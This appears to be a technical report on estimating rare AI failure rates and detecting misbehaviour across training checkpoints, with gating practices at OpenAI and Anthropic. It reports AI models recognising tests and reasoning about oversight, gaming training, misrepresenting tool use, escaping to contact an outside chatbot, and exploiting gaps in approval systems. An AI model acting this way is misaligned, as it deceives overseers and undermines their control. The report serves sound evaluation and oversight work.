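Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on very small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, and compared the estimates with true probabilities measured from about four billion random samples. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With 65,536 model calls, importance sampling gave better estimates than both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolated from the model's internal values.

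The setting was artificial because Wu and Hilton wrote down an exact formula for the inputs, and nobody has one for real customers' inputs. A developer can use its logs to estimate the share of sessions in a broad category, as in the example, but can hardly estimate the probability of one exact conversation. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the method deliberately causes many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

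Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, sample more prompts near them and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, the prompts kept through three stages represent about one in 1,000 of the original distribution. The method needs only the model's replies. It estimated the probability of extremely long output from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts are strings of tokens drawn by a mathematical rule, and changing the rule changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

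### What adversarial search leaves out

Red-teamers and auditing agents can show that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. Wu and Hilton explain that any red-teaming method can become importance sampling, and so yield a rate, if the tester can calculate the ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The tester usually can't calculate it for an expert who improvises or an agent that rewrites the task after every attempt. The developer can still check its logs for how often the conditions behind the failure arise, and build a weighted test around those conditions.

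### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to reuse real conversations. OpenAI takes de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the reply for misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

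OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was closer than a naive guess of no change on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better than that guess's, largely because many of the rates had hardly changed.

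The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They separated the causes of error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

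Replay also reduces evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, whereas it classified nearly all of the conventional evaluations as tests.

However, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For the invented developer, a failure at that rate would happen at least five times a day. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, which would combine replay with importance sampling.

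### Agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change files and call outside services, and a developer can't let an untested model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to network services. They applied this to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had all these resources, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it was wrong 11.6% of the time.

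Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, which is good evidence that the simulation works when a model is tested on its own past sessions. A new model may take a different path, which makes the recorded session less useful. OpenAI has since warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial.

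Tail extrapolation has been tested on agents at a much smaller scale. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, in what they believe is the method's first use outside language models. They designed the task to make the forecast too low by ensuring that the sample usually contained no layouts full of traps, and the forecast was too low. They leave tests at frontier scale to future work.

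For long tasks, the developer can measure an agent's elicitation probability only by running each task repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $200,000 at $2 a run, and would still give only a coarse estimate of each task's failure rate. If every task had a true failure rate of 1%, the highest observed rate would usually be 5% or 6% by chance, and the fitted line would describe a tail that doesn't exist. The developer should rerun the highest-scoring tasks and fit the line using only the new runs.

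### When the assumptions fail

All of these estimates assume that the test represents later use, but the way people use a model changes. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who don't adapt. If someone posts a wording online that makes the hypothetical model fail 10% of the time, and 100 people a day try it, they will cause ten failures a day, whereas a rate of one in ten million would have caused one every ten days.

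The 95% figure at the start of this section assumes that sessions fail independently, but they can also fail together. Suppose customers run automated jobs in batches of 1,000 nearly identical sessions, and either a whole batch fails or none of it does. An average rate describes this risk poorly, because the expected number of failures in 30 days is still three, but the chance of any failure falls to about 0.3%. If a failure does happen, 1,000 sessions fail at once.

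The tail of rare failures can change a lot even when the model seems to have hardly changed. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a small model had to keep a password secret. Light fine-tuning barely altered its output probabilities by their overall measure, yet the highest chance of a leak on unseen passwords fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average. This training targeted the tail, so an ordinary update might change it less, but it could also make rare failures more likely.

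### When to redo the estimate

A tail estimate therefore applies only to one version of a model, with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and to one population of users. The invented developer should make one at week 24, using staff sessions with its previous model, because internal use is about to begin. It needs another at week 28 for the version that customers will get, using customer conversations. Further training, new standing instructions or a changed safeguard makes an estimate out of date, even if the average scores stay the same. The developer can reuse the queries and the grading instructions, but it has to measure the probabilities again.

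The developer should also refresh the conversations. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent traffic. Old conversations are least useful when the developer adds a new tool, because users could not have asked the model to use it. The developer then has to write new scenarios or begin with a small group of users, and should assume that the old tail estimate does not cover the new tool.

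## Telling a real change between checkpoints from noise

During reinforcement learning, the hypothetical developer saves a new version of its model every two days. Each version may fail at a slightly different rate from the last, but much of the change in test results will be due to chance. While the run continues, the developer has to decide which changes to investigate.

### What a series of checkpoints adds

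A test of the finished model can show that a behaviour exists, but not when it began. If the developer has tested every checkpoint and a behaviour first appears at the thirteenth, the cause probably lies in the two days of training since the twelfth. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside assessors and the developer pick two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and that the developer share only the training data from between them.

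A developer that kept its checkpoints can also search them afterwards to find where a behaviour began. With 28 checkpoints, it tests the fourteenth, then the seventh or the twenty-first depending on the result, and keeps halving the range until it finds the starting point, which takes at most five tests. This works only if the behaviour persists once it has begun.

The developer can then return to the last clean checkpoint, fix whatever the training rewarded by mistake, and continue. Returning to checkpoint 5 means repeating ten days of training if the developer notices the problem at checkpoint 10, and 46 days if it notices only at checkpoint 28. Apollo Research warns against relying too heavily on such repairs. If a developer responds to every alarm with training data that makes the model look better, the behaviour may continue without being detected.

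Apollo's main argument is that a model that hides its aims might visibly game its training in the middle of a run but stop showing it before the end, so a test of the final checkpoint would find nothing. Apollo considers this likely, though it says it is very uncertain. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. Apollo also points out that tests of intermediate checkpoints can run alongside training and so need not delay a release, which is true whether or not models behave this way.

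### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose the developer runs ten tests, two in each of its five risk areas, at all 28 checkpoints, and compares each result with the same test's result before reinforcement learning. At the usual 5% significance level, those 280 comparisons will produce about 14 false alarms (280 × 0.05) even if the model never changes, and about half of them will look like improvements.

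The false alarms also tend to cluster, because all 28 comparisons on one test share the same baseline. If the baseline sample happened to contain unusually few failures, many later checkpoints will look worse by comparison. Six alarms in a row can therefore come from one unlucky sample.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each comparison must then reach a level of 0.05/280, or one in 5,600, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole run stays below 5%. The price is a loss of power, which is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of trials needed to tell two rates apart. For separate samples it reduces to

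*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

trials at each checkpoint, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, *z*₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5%) and *z*₂ on the power (0.84 for 80%). For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so *n* is about 2,300. The strict level raises *z*₁ to 3.75 and *n* to about 6,200.

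| Trials per checkpoint | Significance level | False alarms expected if nothing changes | Chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% | Cost of all 280 tests at $2 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 14 | 26% | $280,000 |
| 2,300 | 5% | 14 | 80% | $1.3 million |
| 2,300 | 5%/280 | 0.05 | 17% | $1.3 million |
| 6,200 | 5%/280 | 0.05 | 80% | $3.5 million |

These are independent trials. Repeats of the same scenario count for less, as they do when a developer estimates a single rate.

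A developer willing to accept a few false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms. It ranks the 280 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/280, and flags everything up to that rank. If 20 comparisons have p-values below 0.36%, it flags all 20, and on average at most one of them is a false alarm. The gain in power over Bonferroni can be modest. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the procedure had 26% power on pass-or-fail scores, compared with 21% for Bonferroni. With either method, the correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, not only the ones that looked interesting, and the *evalci* library applies it this way.

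Retesting is often cheaper than a strict correction. The developer screens with 2,300 trials at the 5% level, then runs 6,200 fresh trials on each checkpoint that raised an alarm and does the same for the baselines. The retest reduces about 14 false alarms to fewer than one, while a doubled failure rate that the screen detected is almost always detected again. This costs about $1.6 million in total, less than half as much as the strict correction, and has nearly the same power.

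### The same tasks at every checkpoint

If every checkpoint attempts the same scenarios, the developer can subtract the results scenario by scenario, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. In Kotawala's formula, the bracket then shrinks by

2ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results on the same scenario. With ρ at 0.5, the 2,300 trials fall to about 1,220 and the 6,200 to about 3,280. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra trials. Miller's worked example puts the cut in variance at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's own formula gives a half.

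Kotawala compared five open models on four public benchmarks and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. The benchmarks scored answers as right or wrong, and models tend to miss the same hard questions. Pairing may help less with rare misbehaviour. If a new behaviour appears in scenarios that never caused trouble before, the correlation between the two checkpoints' results is close to zero, and pairing barely reduces the number of scenarios needed.

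Kotawala also found that three of five standard power calculators give half the correct number of questions if the user multiplies their output by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. In one example, this gives 515 questions when the comparison needs 1,028.

Differences between checkpoints can cluster too. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, 432 questions would have been enough to confirm the gap between them if the questions were independent. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and accounting for that raised the number of questions needed to 13,621. When a rise is concentrated in one kind of scenario, the developer therefore has a less precise estimate of the average change than the same number of independent trials would give, but also a good clue to the cause.

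Pairing also allows a single test to cover the whole series of checkpoints. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of whether any of several models differ on the same questions. Applied to each of the ten evaluations, it would replace 280 comparisons with ten and cut the expected number of false alarms to 0.5. If the test found a difference, the developer would still have to find out which checkpoint had changed.

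Developers need to compare each checkpoint with the original baseline as well as with the previous checkpoint. Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint and ends at 3.8%. Detecting one such step would take about 163,000 trials, so a developer who compares each checkpoint only with the one before will miss the increase.

The same judge has to grade every checkpoint. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* warns that absolute rates from different judging models are not interchangeable. A developer that upgrades its judge halfway through a run can see a jump in the measured rate even if the model hasn't changed, so it should regrade the saved transcripts of earlier checkpoints with the new judge.

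### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

Some of the movement in scores between checkpoints comes from the model fluctuating during training, rather than from sampling noise or a trend. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. Every checkpoint answered the same questions, so the range came from changes in the models and not from the choice of questions.

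Running more trials does not remove variation in the true failure rate between checkpoints. If that rate varies by 0.3 percentage points, and the developer sets its alarm level to allow for this, 2,300 trials have only a 44% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, and unlimited trials would have a 65% chance. Averaging several checkpoints helps, and Heineman and colleagues found that it consistently improved predictions from benchmark scores.

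In the invented case, the developer could pool its 28 checkpoints in groups of four. It would then need only about 580 trials at each checkpoint, a quarter of the original number, to get 2,300 per group. It would also make only 70 comparisons, which would produce 3.5 false alarms on average instead of 14. Pooling works well for detecting a slow drift but can miss a sudden jump. If the rate jumps from 1% to 2% just before the last checkpoint in a group, the group average rises only to 1.25%, and the developer has a 12% chance of noticing. If it misses the jump, it has to wait eight days for the next group.

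### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids fixed groups by adding up the evidence as it arrives. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the method to find turning points in a model's reasoning, states the rule as

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *Z*ᵢ),

starting from zero, with an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen level *h*. *Z* is the logarithm of how much more likely the new result is if the rate has changed than if it hasn't. For *k* failures in *n* trials, a normal rate of 1% and a feared rate of 2%,

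*Z* = *k* ln(0.02/0.01) + (*n* − *k*) ln(0.98/0.99).

If each checkpoint gets 500 trials, one with *k* failures adds 0.703*k* − 5.08 to the sum. Five failures, the normal number, lower it by 1.56, and ten raise it by 1.96.

Without the reset at zero, a long quiet period would push the sum far below zero, and a real change would first have to bring it back up to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, gives this reason for the reset.

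If the rate is still 1%, a sum that starts at a given checkpoint has at most a one in e^*h* chance of ever reaching *h*. There are 28 possible starting points on each of ten tests, so setting *h* to ln(280/0.05), or 8.63, keeps the chance of any false alarm during the run below 5%. The table shows one test in which the true rate doubles after checkpoint 5.

| Checkpoint | Failures in 500 trials | *Z* | *S* |
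|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.26 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4 | −2.26 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 12 | 3.36 | 4.62 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.55 | 5.17 |
| 9 | 11 | 2.66 | 7.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 | 9.78 (alarm) |

No single result here would have passed the strict correction, since even 12 failures in 500 trials happen by chance about one time in 200. Together, the results are convincing evidence of a change by checkpoint 10. The sum on the chart was last at zero at checkpoint 5, which indicates when the change began, so the developer knows which copy to go back to.

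At this price, running ten tests on all 28 checkpoints costs $280,000. With so few trials, a doubling of the failure rate takes about five checkpoints, or ten days, to trigger the alarm. Larger changes trigger it faster. If the rate jumped to 5%, the expected 25 failures would add 12.5 to the sum and raise the alarm at once. The chart can't reliably detect small changes, because the sum tends to fall at any rate below about 1.44%. A slow drift therefore tends to raise the sum only after the rate passes that point.

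The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the normal rate is 1.2% instead of 1%, the guaranteed limit on false alarms for one test rises from 0.5% to about 32%. Ten thousand baseline trials, which would cost $20,000 per test, would narrow the normal rate to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, so even that many may be too few.

Chart settings that work for one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used such charts to detect drift over the turns of a conversation. Rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one and 1 of 18 in the other. In ordinary conversations, the decline also began at the first turn, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline. The same could happen in reinforcement learning, which is a reason to take the baseline from the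 model before that stage begins.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

A developer who retests a suspicious checkpoint will want to look at the results as they come in, but repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test. If the developer looks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 19% rather than 5%.

A sequential test fixes this by treating the evidence as a bet. The developer starts with a stake of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.01, or 2, and each success by 0.98/0.99. If the true failure rate is 1%, the bet is fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, by a result called Ville's inequality. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) explains, this guarantee holds whatever rule the developer uses for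 stopping. The stake reaches 20 after about 850 trials on average if the true rate is 2%, and after about 130 if the rate is 5%.

*CELEUS* (2026) builds a more general version for language model evaluations, in which the stake grows or shrinks with each score and the evaluator can vary the size of the bet. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to produce an interval that stays valid after every question, so an evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

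The savings are not guaranteed. The bet above assumes a known baseline and a change whose size is chosen in advance. Kotawala's more general test, which assumes neither, needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed test to confirm the same gap on MMLU-Pro. In simulations based on another benchmark, where the fixed test needed 2,362 questions, some runs reached a decision after about 1,000 and others only after about 5,000.

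A sequential test is a poor substitute for the chart over a whole training run. After ten checkpoints of 500 trials each with no change in the failure rate, the stake would be so small that if the rate then doubled, it would take about eight more checkpoints just to restore the stake to 1.

| Method | Slow drift | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison with the previous checkpoint | Poor, since each step is too small | Good |
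| Paired comparison with the original baseline | Good once the drift has added up | Good |
| Pooled neighbouring checkpoints | Good | Poor until the next group |
| Cumulative-sum chart | Good above its break-even rate | Immediate if large, slower if small |
| Sequential test | Only for retesting a suspicious checkpoint | The same |

The developer can run both the paired comparison with the baseline and the chart on the same trials, provided it accounts for both when setting its alarm levels.

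### Evidence from training runs

The best-known example comes from a training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) revisits part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Although this part included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment evaluation cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability evaluations, the share stayed at zero.

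A change of that size is easy to detect. The sample-size formula gives about 40 independent trials per checkpoint, or about 110 with the strict correction for 280 comparisons. A developer would have missed it only by running the wrong tests, such as capability evaluations alone, or by testing no checkpoints during that stage.

It would also have missed much by looking only at misconduct. In a task where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended about where it began, but reasoning about oversight increased. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant in a task about falsifying logs. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a related post, reports that the model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during this kind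 of training.

After that stage, the trend differed between tests. In the log task, reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a task where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Averaging the two tasks would have hidden the increases in the second. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. A grader built around the early vocabulary could have missed these references and recorded a false decline.

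Open models let researchers look more closely at when changes happen. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the same 444 safety prompts to checkpoints from every stage of training, collected eight replies to each prompt, and counted how often the model considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pre-training. It rose when the model learned to imitate example answers, fell sharply after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again by about half over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last models would have missed the fall.

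They also traced part of the cause. On 6,735 prompts that appeared in both earlier stages, 21% of the example answers mentioned being tested, compared with 8% of the better answers in the pairs. The data for the reinforcement learning stage were not available in the same form, so the cause of the last rise is unknown.

The rise during reinforcement learning was uneven. Bharadwaj and Kirk put the effective sample at about 200 per charted point. With samples of that size, independent and unpaired, a rate of 5% has to rise to about 13% before a test has an 80% chance of detecting the change. A single rise or fall is therefore weak evidence of a real change. But the five benchmarks mostly rose and fell together, which independent sampling noise would not produce, so some of the variation was probably real.

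Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the same model family with different prompts and a different judge, collecting 3,000 replies at each stage. For the larger model, the share of replies with at least weak signs of awareness went from 0.9% to 3.4%, then 3.8%, then 6.1%. The step from 3.4% to 3.8% is smaller than its standard error. The last step is about four standard errors, or nearly three if replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, so it is probably real. Heidari and colleagues found no sharp fall in the larger model where Bharadwaj and Kirk did, possibly because the prompts and judges differed. A trend on one test therefore needs to be confirmed on another before it can be taken to hold beyond that test.

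In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on narrow datasets, some of them harmful, and scored each model for misalignment every ten steps. Because full scoring is expensive, they also trained a monitor to predict the result from the model's internal activity on 115 neutral prompts. On 468 checkpoints from datasets the monitor had never seen, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm by the time the share of misaligned answers crossed 6%, the paper's threshold for danger.

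At those error rates, a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false in an ordinary run. Nearly half of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous because the researchers chose data to make them so. If one checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, about two thirds of the alarms would be false. The checkpoints also came from only 36 runs, so they amount to far fewer than 468 independent cases. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to trigger fuller tests and warn that it may need recalibrating if the model or the training method changes.

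Frontier developers publish much less about their own series. OpenAI uses misalignment flags from reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run, but it did not say in its December 2026 post how large a rise in flags would lead it to pause, or how often the flags are false. Live monitoring can supply such flags throughout a run, but a change in the mix of training tasks can look like a change in behaviour. The natural check is to run a fixed test on the checkpoints before and after.

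Outside assessors may be able to examine changes between checkpoints. thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 plan to let METR sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from its largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will also receive training checkpoints to assess the claim that training did not reward subversion.

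## Using results to allow training, internal use and release

Detecting a real change in a model is only useful if the developer acts on it. To ensure this, developers use gates, which are points where work may not continue until they have a specified result. For each gate, the developer has to write down in advance what evidence is needed, which version of the model it must come from, who decides, and what happens if the result is bad or unclear.

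Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's Code is the broadest rule of this kind. Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If they haven't, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. Where necessary, they must also restrict, withhold or recall the model.

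### Unclear results and who settles them

Suppose the invented developer will allow internal use only if its agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1% of test tasks. It runs 1,000 independent trials and finds 5 failures, a rate of 0.5%. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.16% to 1.2%, so the true rate could still be above the limit. If 2,000 more trials produce 10 more failures, the interval narrows to about 0.28% to 0.82%, which is below the limit, and the model passes. The developer has to plan the second round before it sees the results of the first, and its analysis has to account for checking the results twice.

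When weak elicitation makes a result unclear, running more trials won't settle it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This cautious default is good because a weak test then leads to stricter safeguards. If developers could continue unless a test proved danger, they would benefit from testing badly. The Code similarly calls for a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that fail.

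Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version. The Code separates the roles more clearly. At larger companies, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development, since that person would then be judging whether to delay their own project.

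### Continuing a training run

Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, the safety documentation for continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run would ideally be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

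OpenAI added detail on the later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage.

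During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. The evidence for allowing training to continue therefore has to be mostly about the environment. A model that misbehaves in a test may be safe to keep training if it can't reach anything outside its environment, but if it can, even good test scores may not make further training safe. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own sandboxes, after a safety analysis. Developers need to repeat these attacks as training goes on, because a later checkpoint may escape an environment that contained an earlier one.

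Research can also use larger configurations than customers will ever get. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A safety case based on tests of a single agent would not cover such a run.

The guidelines also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set blocking thresholds for this, levels at which work must stop. A developer can derive such a level from the failure rate it wants to rule out. Let *f* be the share of test cases in which the model fails and *a* the share in which it behaves well after recognising the test. In the worst case, it would have failed in every one of those recognised cases if it had thought they were real, so its failure rate in real versions of the same cases could be as high as

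*f* + *a*.

If a model never fails a test but recognises 2% of the cases as tests, its real failure rate on such cases could be up to 2%, before allowing for sampling error. OpenAI and Apollo Research found a recognition rate of 20.6% late in their study of o3's training, at which the real failure rate could be over 20%. A developer that wants to rule out failures in more than 5% of such cases therefore has to set its blocking threshold for recognition below 5%. This calculation is pessimistic, because the model might have passed the cases it recognised anyway. But it could still underestimate the failure rate, because it counts only the recognition that the developer can detect.

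A gate also needs a mechanism to enforce it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system through which OpenAI controls its research computing. Every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and the software that runs the model needs the system's authorization before it produces any output. If the system fails, frontier research models can't produce any output until it is working again.

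The slowest part of stopping a run can be the human decision. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training managed to contact an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its central system now stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this shortens only the last step. Pausing runs automatically on urgent alerts, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend, would save more time. It is sensible to let any safety engineer on duty stop a run and to require a formal review before it restarts.

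Capability results can also block training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run after preliminary evidence in August 2026 that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared capability limits for the whole industry. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity alone would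 therefore have much the same weakness as a count of training compute, and the other evaluations would have to measure most of what reinforcement learning adds.

### Starting internal deployment

Internal deployment takes the model out of its isolated environment. At OpenAI, the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Safety then depends less on containment and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

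Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. For example, a model that writes its intention to cheat into its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay recorded coding sessions to measure general tendencies. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in public releases. The test results should come from the exact version that staff will use, with the tools and permissions they will give it.

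OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document for regulators, covers less than the November review. Its risk assessment applies to released models, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where a model might get around oversight. The November review is therefore the better guide to what OpenAI does at this decision point.

Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, and its Risk Reports cover models that it hasn't released. These reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 report discusses two internal models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

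Anthropic's February 2026 report drew its evidence about sabotage from expectations based on earlier models and training incentives, and from the results of alignment tests done before deployment. Experience with earlier models is reasonable evidence as long as the new model resembles them. This evidence is weakest after a large jump in capability, when the developer most needs to know what the model will do.

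The reports also rate the risks. Anthropic described the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior staff argued for and against raising the risk level. Some disagreement is to be expected when a few words have to summarise 186 pages. A rating can serve as a gate only if the developer has decided what action each level requires before staff debate which level applies.

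A periodic report can't replace a review of each model, because a model that enters use just after one report may have to wait months for the next. Faults can also last longer than the interval between reports. The August report disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which, according to ai.rud.is, led to a retroactive change in one of the ratings. If the classifier was off for all of the affected conversations, one weekly test request through that route would have exposed the gap within a week.

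In 2026, after several incidents, OpenAI paused its staff's use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. In one incident, each step looked acceptable by itself, but together the steps could produce an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn what an approval system fails to catch. It rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions and turned the incidents into new evaluations.

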